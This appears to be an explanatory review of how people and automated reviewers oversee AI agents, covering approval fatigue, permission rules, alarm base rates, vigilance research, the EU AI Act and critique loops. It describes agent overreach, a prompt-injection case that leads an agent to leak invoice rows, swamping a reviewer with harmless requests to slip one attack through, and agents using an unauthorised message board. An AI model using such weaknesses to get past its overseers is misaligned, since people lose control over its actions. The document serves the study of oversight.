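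The 17% is more surprising than the drop, because it means five out of six testers approved a clearly dangerous command before the session was long enough to tire them much. Some may have picked up the habit of approving requests in their own work. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to files that weren't theirs. Sending people fewer requests would not quickly solve any of these problems.

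Anthropic ran this experiment on its own product and used it to justify making automated review the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. Willison accepts that people tire of confirming things, but points out that the automated reviewer still let 11% of the commands through. The artificial workspace probably made testers more careless than the owner of a real customer database would be. Because each person saw only one planted command, the results cannot show whether a few testers are always vigilant or most are vigilant sometimes. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands.

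Automated review also did better in the company's data from real use, but this comparison is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users were not assigned to a mode at random, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

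Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice could be right despite the experiment, which did not test supervisors who rarely get requests. A supervisor whose only request all day is to delete records from a live database may well read it more carefully than a tester reads the sixtieth request of a session.

### How automated permission review works

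Anthropic's automated reviewer is a language model. In the version the company first described, it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Harmless actions such as reading files skip the review. For everything else, the reviewer first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it considers the same command again, this time reasoning step by step.

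The second look greatly reduces false alarms but lets more real dangers through. In 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two steps together blocked 0.4%. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, the quick check alone missed 6.6% and the two steps together missed 17%.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had said "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, and the model treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. The same could happen with the customer records, because an automated reviewer can detect that a command deletes 40,000 records, but not that the staff expected about 400, unless somebody put that in the request.

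When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness goes back to asking the user. People still answer some requests, but far fewer than before.

### Rules that say "ask"

Users could also cut down on requests by setting rules in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant handled their email and a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

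One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which let 8 actions through and sent 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. The first group blocked 59.6% of it and the second 53.9%. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the first group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

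Most of the rules left the decision to be made case by case. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Every access to private information that day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked no legitimate access, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They could not have known this when they set the rule, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice.

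The rule-writers approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that answered every request. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the rule-writers answered only 10.9 requests on average, while the others answered 18. The rule-writers may have felt protected by their rules, but the study cannot show why they approved more.

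Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, because a user who knowingly agrees to something extra has authorised it. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, whatever the participant thinks of it. In the group that decided everything, 88.2% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, and many probably liked the idea. Yan's measure is more convincing for actions such as publicly posting that the user is travelling. In the same group, 20.6% approved that action, as did 48.4% of the rule-writers who were asked.

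The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and nobody's money or messages were at stake. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the random assignment had finished, but the result was similar without them. The participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they read plain descriptions instead of commands, and because more than a third of the actions were overreach, which gave them a reason to keep looking for problems.

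### How many requests are too many

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) asks readers to compare two guards, programs that decide which actions need a person's approval. One sends the reviewer five requests a day and the other sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth request, the second guard's reviewer may be approving everything, including the one action that matters, even though that guard looks safer.

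Turan turns this into a model. The guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and any action that scores above a threshold goes to the reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on how many requests have come so far:

$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(r_{\min},\ 1-0.02\cdot\max(0,\ \ell-C)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the request's place in the sequence and $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to request $C$. Each further request lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until the chance reaches the minimum $r_{\min}$, which Turan sets at 0.2. With a lower threshold, fewer dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer tires sooner.

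In an example with invented numbers, an agent takes 100 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The reviewer can review 20. The 20 actions the guard scores highest include 6 of the dangerous ones, the top 40 include 8, and the top 60 include 9. Requests arrive in no particular order.

| Requests sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of catching one | Dangerous actions caught |
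|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.90 | 7.2 |
| 60 | 9 | 0.73 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.52 | 5.2 |

With 40 requests, the reviewer is fully reliable for the first 20. Over the next 20, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls from 0.98 to 0.60 and averages 0.79. The average over all 40 is 0.895, so the expected number caught is $8\times0.895\approx7.2$ of the eight dangerous actions included. This is the best result in the table, and no other number of requests does better if the remaining dangerous actions are spread evenly between the rows. Asking about all 100 actions also shows the reviewer the last two dangerous ones, but the extra harmless requests cause the reviewer to miss more of the other eight.

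Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions, chosen to be difficult, with a language model as the guard. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy was to seek approval for 64% of actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones still went ahead. Seeking approval for every action raised that share to 57%. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the guard sought approval for 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sought approval for 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

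These are simulations, and Turan says nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers. The curve also starts too high, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even when fresh. Applying that figure to the whole curve in the example would leave 40 as the best number of requests, but the reviewer would catch only about 1.2 of the 10 dangerous actions. At that level, finding a better reviewer would matter more than finding the right number of requests.

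The result also depends on the order of the requests. If the reviewer could look at the riskiest ones first, the extra requests at the end would do no harm in this model. But an agent that has to wait for each answer before continuing can't collect its requests and sort them. People may also disagree about which requests are risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately about the 125 actions.

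### When nothing in the request looks wrong

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a bad action that a careful reader would approve, whereas the results above all concern actions that such a reader could recognise as bad. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may send files, and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file would still break the user's one restriction, because it contains the raw rows that the agent copied several steps earlier.

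An honest mistake can have the same structure. Suppose the agent moving the customer records saves its backup in a temporary folder and, 50 requests later, asks to empty temporary folders. Even a rested reviewer with unlimited time would have no reason to refuse if shown only that command.

Approving an action is like spotting an odd item among routine ones only when the request shows what is odd. Often it doesn't, even for a single command. Zhong and colleagues mention a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in the script run. They list uninformative requests as a cause in 31 of their 290 reports.

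Hossain and colleagues propose showing the reviewer the consequence of an action. Their interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, repeats the user's original restriction word for word and names the file and recipient. It states above the buttons that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement, which come from a separate monitor that tracks the sources used in each file and doesn't rely on the agent's own account.

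The researchers tested four versions of a request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
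| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last two versions contained the same information, and the adjusted difference between them was 7.9 points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Arranging the facts around the consequence may help, but the study is too small to be sure. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either version. The consequence view also took twice as long as a short description, so a reviewer with limited attention could handle fewer requests.

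The monitor was more effective when it could block actions itself. In 120 runs containing an attack, it cut the runs in which one agent carried out an unsafe action from 52 to 6, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. But the monitor needs a complete record of what the agent has done. When part of the record was missing and the monitor blocked anything it could not trace, only 76.7% of harmless tasks succeeded. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

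Zhong and colleagues go further and let most commands run before anybody approves them. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes in a holding area, lists what each command added, altered or deleted, and changes the real files only after the user accepts the result. It interrupts the user only for access that the rules don't yet cover, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a leak. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the user could still reject it in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

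This approach cannot help with an email, because the agent cannot recall it once sent. But databases can similarly hold changes until someone commits them. The supervisor of the customer migration could then see "40,000 records deleted" before the deletion became final, but would still have to realise that 40,000 was far too many.

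## Detecting anomalies while the agent runs

To realise that 40,000 deletions is far too many, the supervisor needs an expectation to compare the number with. That expectation can come from the approved plan, the agent's usual behaviour or the norms of the setting it works in.

An agent that deletes 40,000 records when its plan mentions about 400 duplicates has departed from the plan. If it removed about 1% of the records from each of five other databases it cleaned up, removing a third this time departs from its usual behaviour, whatever the plan said. If nobody at the company touches the customer table on the last day of the month, when the bills go out, an agent that works on it that day departs from the norms of the setting, even if it follows the plan and behaves as usual.

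None of these baselines is complete. A plan that only mentions "clearing duplicates" gives no number to compare the agent's actions with. Usual behaviour takes time to establish, and the company may have to establish it again when the agent's model changes. Norms are often unwritten, so software cannot check actions against them until a person writes them down.

An anomalous action can be sensible, as when an agent opens a log file for the first time because its first connection failed. Conversely, the agent that mistakenly merges the mother's and daughter's records doesn't depart from anything written down. It is following the plan's instruction to remove duplicates, it always treats shared addresses this way, and the total looks right. *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2021) gives the example of a household robot that is told, "Put the baby on the balcony!"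 No word in the command suggests danger, but carrying it out in freezing weather could do serious harm.

### From expectation to intervention

Detecting and handling an anomaly takes several steps, and a failure at any of them can result in damage. Somebody first needs an expectation, such as "about 400 deletions", and a signal that would look different if the expectation were wrong, such as a running count of deleted records. An alarm then draws attention to the difference. The remaining steps are to diagnose the cause and intervene, for example by stopping the run, undoing the changes or taking over by hand.

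Software is better than people at producing signals and alarms. It can count every deletion and sound an alarm at the 1,001st, at any hour. Qi and colleagues list anomaly monitors and a way to roll changes back among the safeguards that run alongside an agent, and they give people separate channels for alerts, approvals and taking over. Software can also learn some expectations from earlier runs. But in this case only the staff know that there should be about 400 duplicates, and the alarm exists only because someone thought deletions were worth counting.

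Diagnosis usually takes both a search through the data and knowledge of the company's customers. To discover that the agent matched blank phone numbers, somebody has to look at which records disappeared and what they have in common. An AI model can do much of that search, and may well find the blank phone numbers before a person would. But the company has to say whether the deleted records belonged to real customers.

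Software and a person can also share the intervention, with the software pausing the agent as soon as the alarm sounds and the person then deciding whether to resume, undo the changes or give up. But a pause can itself do harm. A migration that stops halfway may leave some customers in the old database and some in the new one while the sales staff keep entering orders in both.

### Why most alarms can be false

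A detector scores a hit when it sounds an alarm for a dangerous action, a miss when it stays silent for one, and a false alarm when it sounds an alarm for a harmless action. The hit rate is the share of dangerous actions that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that do. When an alarm sounds, a supervisor needs to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are dangerous.

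Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. A detector catches 89% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's automated permission reviewer did in the experiment with 1,053 testers, and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous, and 89 of these set off the alarm. The other 99,900 are harmless, but 1% of them, or 999, set it off too. Only 89 of the 1,088 alarms are real, which is about 8%. With base rate $b$, hit rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

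$$\frac{bh}{bh+(1-b)f}=\frac{0.001\times0.89}{0.001\times0.89+0.999\times0.01}\approx0.08.$$

The next table keeps the hit rate at 89% and changes the other two numbers.

| Dangerous actions | Real alarms, with 1% false alarms | Real alarms, with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% |

Each column shows, from top to bottom, what happens as agents become safer. If a new model takes dangerous actions one-tenth as often and the detector stays the same, a much smaller share of the alarms is real, even though the overall risk is lower.

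In the 8% case, the supervisor gets about eleven false alarms for each real one and will soon expect the next alarm to be false. Laboratory research suggests that this expectation makes people miss more of the real ones. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research on sustained attention, describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people rows of six discs and asked them to report any row where one disc was slightly larger. The larger disc appeared in between 2% and 36% of rows, and the more common it was, the more often people reported it, both correctly and incorrectly. If the supervisor behaves similarly and dismisses, for example, half of the real alarms, only 44.5% of the dangerous actions are stopped, instead of the 89% that the detector catches.

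A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth having. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, a supervisor spends about an hour finding each dangerous action. That hour is worth spending if the action would have destroyed the customer table, but probably not if it would have given a file the wrong name. The number of actions also matters. One agent that takes 1,000 actions a day produces about 11 alarms, which a supervisor can manage, but 100 such agents produce nearly 1,100.

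Spielberg and Azaria deliberately accept false alarms. They propose scoring each action by the harm it could do, and would let software flag "Add some detergent to the laundry!" as well as adding detergent to a salad, because the simple models they had in mind could not tell the two apart. Current models can, but the method for setting the alarm's threshold does not depend on the model. Several people label a sample of actions by whether the agent should ask permission first. The designer then picks the highest threshold that still flags, for example, 95% of the actions that need permission. This sets the hit rate on the sample but does not limit the false-alarm rate. The designer also cannot use the sample to estimate how many alarms to expect on an ordinary day, because its actions are spread evenly from harmless to very harmful, while almost all actions on an ordinary day are harmless.

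Watching fewer actions also makes alarms more believable. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by customers' agents as irreversible. At that rate, 800 of the actions in the example above would be irreversible. If these included all 100 dangerous actions, a detector that watched only those 800, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, would raise 89 real alarms and 7 false ones. In practice it would raise more false alarms, because deleting an obsolete table looks much more like deleting the customer table than reading a file does. It would also miss damage that builds up through small reversible steps.

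### How attention declines

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals. Mackworth built a dial like a clock face, with a hand that moved in single steps, and asked people to report when it occasionally made a double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

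According to *The vigilance decrement*, Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. Urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. This suggests that telling staff to watch an agent carefully is a weak main safeguard for a company.

The cause of the decline is still disputed. Two experiments published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions. In one, people became worse at telling a target from a non-target. In the other, they could tell the difference as well as before but became more reluctant to report a target when in doubt. A simpler possibility, raised in the review, is that people look away or think about something else part of the time. The remedy may depend on the cause. Showing supervisors the anomalies they have missed might help those who have become too reluctant to report them, but supervisors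 who have looked away need a loud noise to draw their attention back.

Hardly anything happened on Mackworth's clock, while an agent's trace can fill a screen faster than anyone can read it. A busier display can make monitoring worse. In a study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 48 men monitored simulated air traffic for two hours, each following 4, 8 or 16 aircraft. Those with 16 became steadily slower to notice the critical signals, while the other two groups showed no decline. A developer running a dozen agents at once may be in a similar position to the men with 16 aircraft.

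Agents can also produce more output than people can read, however attentive they are. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board in about five days. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were themselves often unreliable.

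### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automatic alarms do not free the operator of an automated factory from monitoring. Nobody can watch for rare faults for much more than half an hour, so an alarm has to do it. Someone must then notice when the alarm stops working, and an operator who has seen it work for months won't be looking. Making operators write down readings at intervals does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge recommends "alarms on alarms" where a rare event needs a quick response, but warns that too many flashing lights confuse people.

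A factory installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge calls this checking "an impossible task" because the controller takes more factors into account, and works faster, than a person can follow. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable and can't work out what the right ones would have been.

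That conclusion is too strong for many AI agents. The supervisor of the migration does not have to repeat the agent's work to see that 40,000 is much more than 400. Unlike a chemical reaction, an agent can usually wait while someone reads its trace. But the argument applies where only someone as good at the task as the agent can check its answer. A supervisor who has never designed a database can tell whether the new one opens, but not whether it will still work with ten times as many customers.

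Monitoring alone can leave people poorly prepared to intervene. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring lacks that knowledge when the alarm goes off and may also be out of practice, yet needs more skill than normal because something has usually gone wrong by then. Similarly, somebody who takes over the customer migration after the fiftieth command has to find out what the agent has already moved before they can safely move anything else.

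Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so nothing looks wrong until the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore says that automatic systems "should fail obviously". AI agents often hide failures because they try another approach when one fails, which is part of what makes them useful. Suppose the backup of the customer records fails because the disk is full, and the agent then backs up only the tables that fit. The run continues without an error message, so the supervisor has no reason to look. The company could prevent this by having the software around the agent record every failed command and raise an alarm when one concerns the backup, whatever the agent does next.

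Bainbridge considers simulator training useful because operators can practise on faults that rarely occur in the plant. Making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert would be a mistake because they would stop trusting it. The last irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training their operators.

### Defects that set off no alarm

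Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, compared obvious failures with hidden ones. They asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent whose output they controlled. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, such as returning nothing, which made the automatic checks fail and brought up a comment about the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions.

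Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The researchers say people readily identified the visible failures but give no catch rate for them. Participants also had little choice but to deal with the visible failures, since they couldn't hand in a task until its checks passed.

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met every requirement. The paper reports these ratings only for the tasks with silent defects, where the average was 4.13. Participants who missed the defect rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 79% of cases.

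| What the faulty code did | Participants who fixed it | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Kept a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Kept the first waiting-list request it met, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
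| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The share of people who fixed the defect ranges from 8% to 75% across tasks, while average confidence stays between 3.8 and 4.5, so a company could not find the bad results by asking its reviewers how sure they were. The individual rates are rough because each task had only about a dozen people.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the compulsory checks, but what they did often could not have exposed the defect. In the billing task, running the supplied example again would not reveal it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 34 of the 43 misses, participants never produced evidence of this kind. In 5 others they saw the wrong result but didn't understand what it meant, and in the last 4 they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Most misses therefore happened before diagnosis or repair,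 because participants had not thought of the way the code could be wrong and so had no reason to test for it.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone was about to miss a defect. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing, but none of these measures reliably distinguished the people who caught a defect from those who missed it. The time spent on a task was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded, so a program that treated typing as a sign of attention would rate them as more attentive on the tasks where they missed the defect.

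An obvious failure may make people more careful for a while. When a silent defect came directly after a visible one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Feedback may have had a larger effect. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and one participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions", a suspicion people rarely have at work.

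The tasks were short and low-stakes, and the participants judged finished code. Someone watching a live agent has less time to think up a test. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect. If people catch fewer targets when targets are rare, as in the experiment with the discs, they may well do worse than 39% with an agent that is nearly always right. One regular AI user whom the team interviewed beforehand explained why: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

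### Whether experienced users monitor better

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it act without asking, but they also interrupt it more, according to data from Anthropic. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. New users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

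Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that the rise in interruptions indicates some form of active monitoring, and that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight.

The figures fit that account, but they would also fit users who monitor no better than before. A user who is asked to approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once that user turns approvals off, they can only object by interrupting. A fair comparison would count refusals and interruptions together. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default settings steer new users towards approving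 each action.

Longer turns could also raise the share of turns that users interrupt. If a user had a 5% chance of interrupting each minute, doubling the turn from one minute to two would raise the chance per turn to almost 10%, even if the user watched no more closely. Anthropic reports that the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The published figures do not show whether experienced users have longer turns than new ones.

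The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had already received enough help, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about the requirements. Some of the corrections must have followed a user noticing something wrong, but many of the other interruptions had nothing to do with anomalies.

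Anthropic's interruption rate can't show that experienced users monitor better, because it doesn't measure how often something went wrong that deserved an interruption or how often the user caught it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone, which could be good judgement if those turns were fine. Dissanayake and colleagues measured both the defects and how often users caught them, in a small group, and found that people who often used AI agents caught no more silent defects than those who seldom did. Programming skill made more difference. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people.

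On complicated tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. By asking, an agent can reach a supervisor who is not watching, and it explains what it is unsure about. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. It also cannot ask about a mistake it has not recognised. For example, an agent that believes a shared address means a duplicate will not ask about the mother and daughter.

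### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes anomaly detection in its rules on human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and some areas of education and medicine. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count, but one that tidies a customer database probably would not. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits and monitor their operation, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Overseers must also be able to override a system's output or stop the system, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

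These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a product with its own EU safety rules. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

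Article 14 qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate and proportionate" and sets no minimum hit rate or maximum number of false alarms. It requires a stop button or similar means of halting the system "in a safe state", which is a sensible condition because stopping a migration halfway can leave things unsafe. But a system could meet these requirements with a screen of readings and a working button, even if nobody noticed any anomalies.

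How strict the requirement is will depend on how regulators test it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether the oversight works. A checklist could establish that the overseer has a written list of requirements, a way to inspect the results and the means to correct them. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had all of these and still missed 61% of the silent defects. An experiment could plant anomalies during ordinary work and count how many the overseer catches and how many harmless events they stop. The anomalies would have to be realistically rare, so the test would take a long time, which is much of why it would be expensive.

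## Criticising an attempt so that the agent can revise it

The merged record of the mother and daughter sets off no alarm, but in the reflection stage someone can still find it in the finished copy and have the agent try again.

*Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "human reflection" for a step earlier in the loop, in which a user or an outside expert comments on the agent's plan until they approve it. The agent has not run any of the plan at that point, so this is plan validation.

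### The Reflexion procedure

An agent can also review its own work, as in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). The agent attempts the task, and an evaluator, which may be a set of tests, a fixed rule or another language model, decides whether it succeeded. After a failure, a language model reads the trace and the verdict and writes a short lesson in ordinary language. The agent then starts the task again with the lesson added to its instructions. This repeats until an attempt passes or the attempts run out. The model's weights stay the same, and the agent keeps only the last one to three lessons.

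In one example, an agent in a text-based simulation of a house has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It finds both on the first desk, picks up the mug, walks to the second desk and tries to switch on the lamp, which is still on the first. Afterwards it writes a note saying that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp is on the first desk. On its second attempt it goes straight to that desk and succeeds. The agent's explanation for its failure is doubtful, since the order of the search did no harm, but the note also gave the lamp's location, which was enough to correct the mistake. Over repeated rounds, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks.

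The procedure depends heavily on the evaluator. On 50 difficult programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt and 68% when it wrote its own tests, ran them and wrote a lesson after each failure. When the researchers removed the tests but kept the lessons, it solved only 52%, because it could not tell when its code was already right and went on to break it. Each result differs from the single-attempt score by only four problems, and the model is from 2023, but any agent that revises without a reliable way to check its work could make the same mistake. On another set of problems, 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, so the agent often stopped too soon and did slightly worse than with a single attempt.

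In the customer migration, the evaluator might compare the number of records with the expected total. One wrong merge hardly changes that total, so the evaluator accepts the attempt and the agent writes no lesson. A person can overrule the verdict and write the lesson. They can also correct a lesson the agent wrote, such as "merge fewer records", which would leave real duplicates in place.

### What a critique adds to a score

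A reviewer might write: "Record 2,114 combines Anna Keller with her daughter Maria. The agent took the shared address as proof that they were one customer. It should also compare first names and dates of birth." From this, the agent can learn where it went wrong, why, and what to change, none of which it could learn from a score.

If the agent knew only the location of the error, it could separate the Kellers but would have no reason to check other households. Once it knows the cause, it can search for every pair it merged because of an address. The suggested remedy helps it avoid another rule that would fail, such as matching on surname and address. The reviewer's remedy may be wrong, though, because many of the old records may have no date of birth. An agent that also knows the cause can then look for another way to tell the two women apart.

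In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem and compared two kinds of feedback. After a wrong answer, the model received either a second model's explanation of the mistake or only the information that the answer was wrong. The second model had the correct answer, and a worked solution where one existed, but could not reveal the answer. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with explanations, 26.7 points more than without them. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to eight of them.

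An explanation helps little if the agent could have worked it out itself. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 30 tasks that require specialist knowledge, where a grader checks each answer against a list of requirements. Five models had five attempts at each task. The researchers counted how many of the requirements that a model failed at first were met in its best later attempt.

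| What the model received after a failure | Failed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so each attempt was a fresh start | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model that did not know the requirements | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model that knew the requirements | 73.8% |

The uninformed critic was no more useful than starting again. Knowing the requirements mattered more than who wrote the critique. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of the 30 tasks at the first attempt but half within five attempts, using critiques it wrote with access to the requirements. The informed critics in effect passed on part of the marking scheme. A person who reviews the customer records does the same when they explain that the company wants one record per person, so the comparison is less unfair than it looks.

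### When an agent can correct itself

If the requirements are what matters, an agent that can work them out from the task should be able to correct itself. Results for current models fit this. Yen and colleagues gave models programming problems and told them only that their code had failed. With this feedback over five attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more of the problems than it did in five independent attempts. It could often work out why the code had failed. Two weaker models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, gained at most 3.3 points. On the specialist tasks, the same feedback added only about one point on average across six models.

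Even Sonnet had some outside help, since a reliable test showed when it should stop. Without feedback, most models in *RefineBench* (2025) gained little from five rounds of revising their own answers to problems from 11 fields. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, kept fixing aspects they had already dealt with. Most models improved considerably once they received feedback on what was missing.

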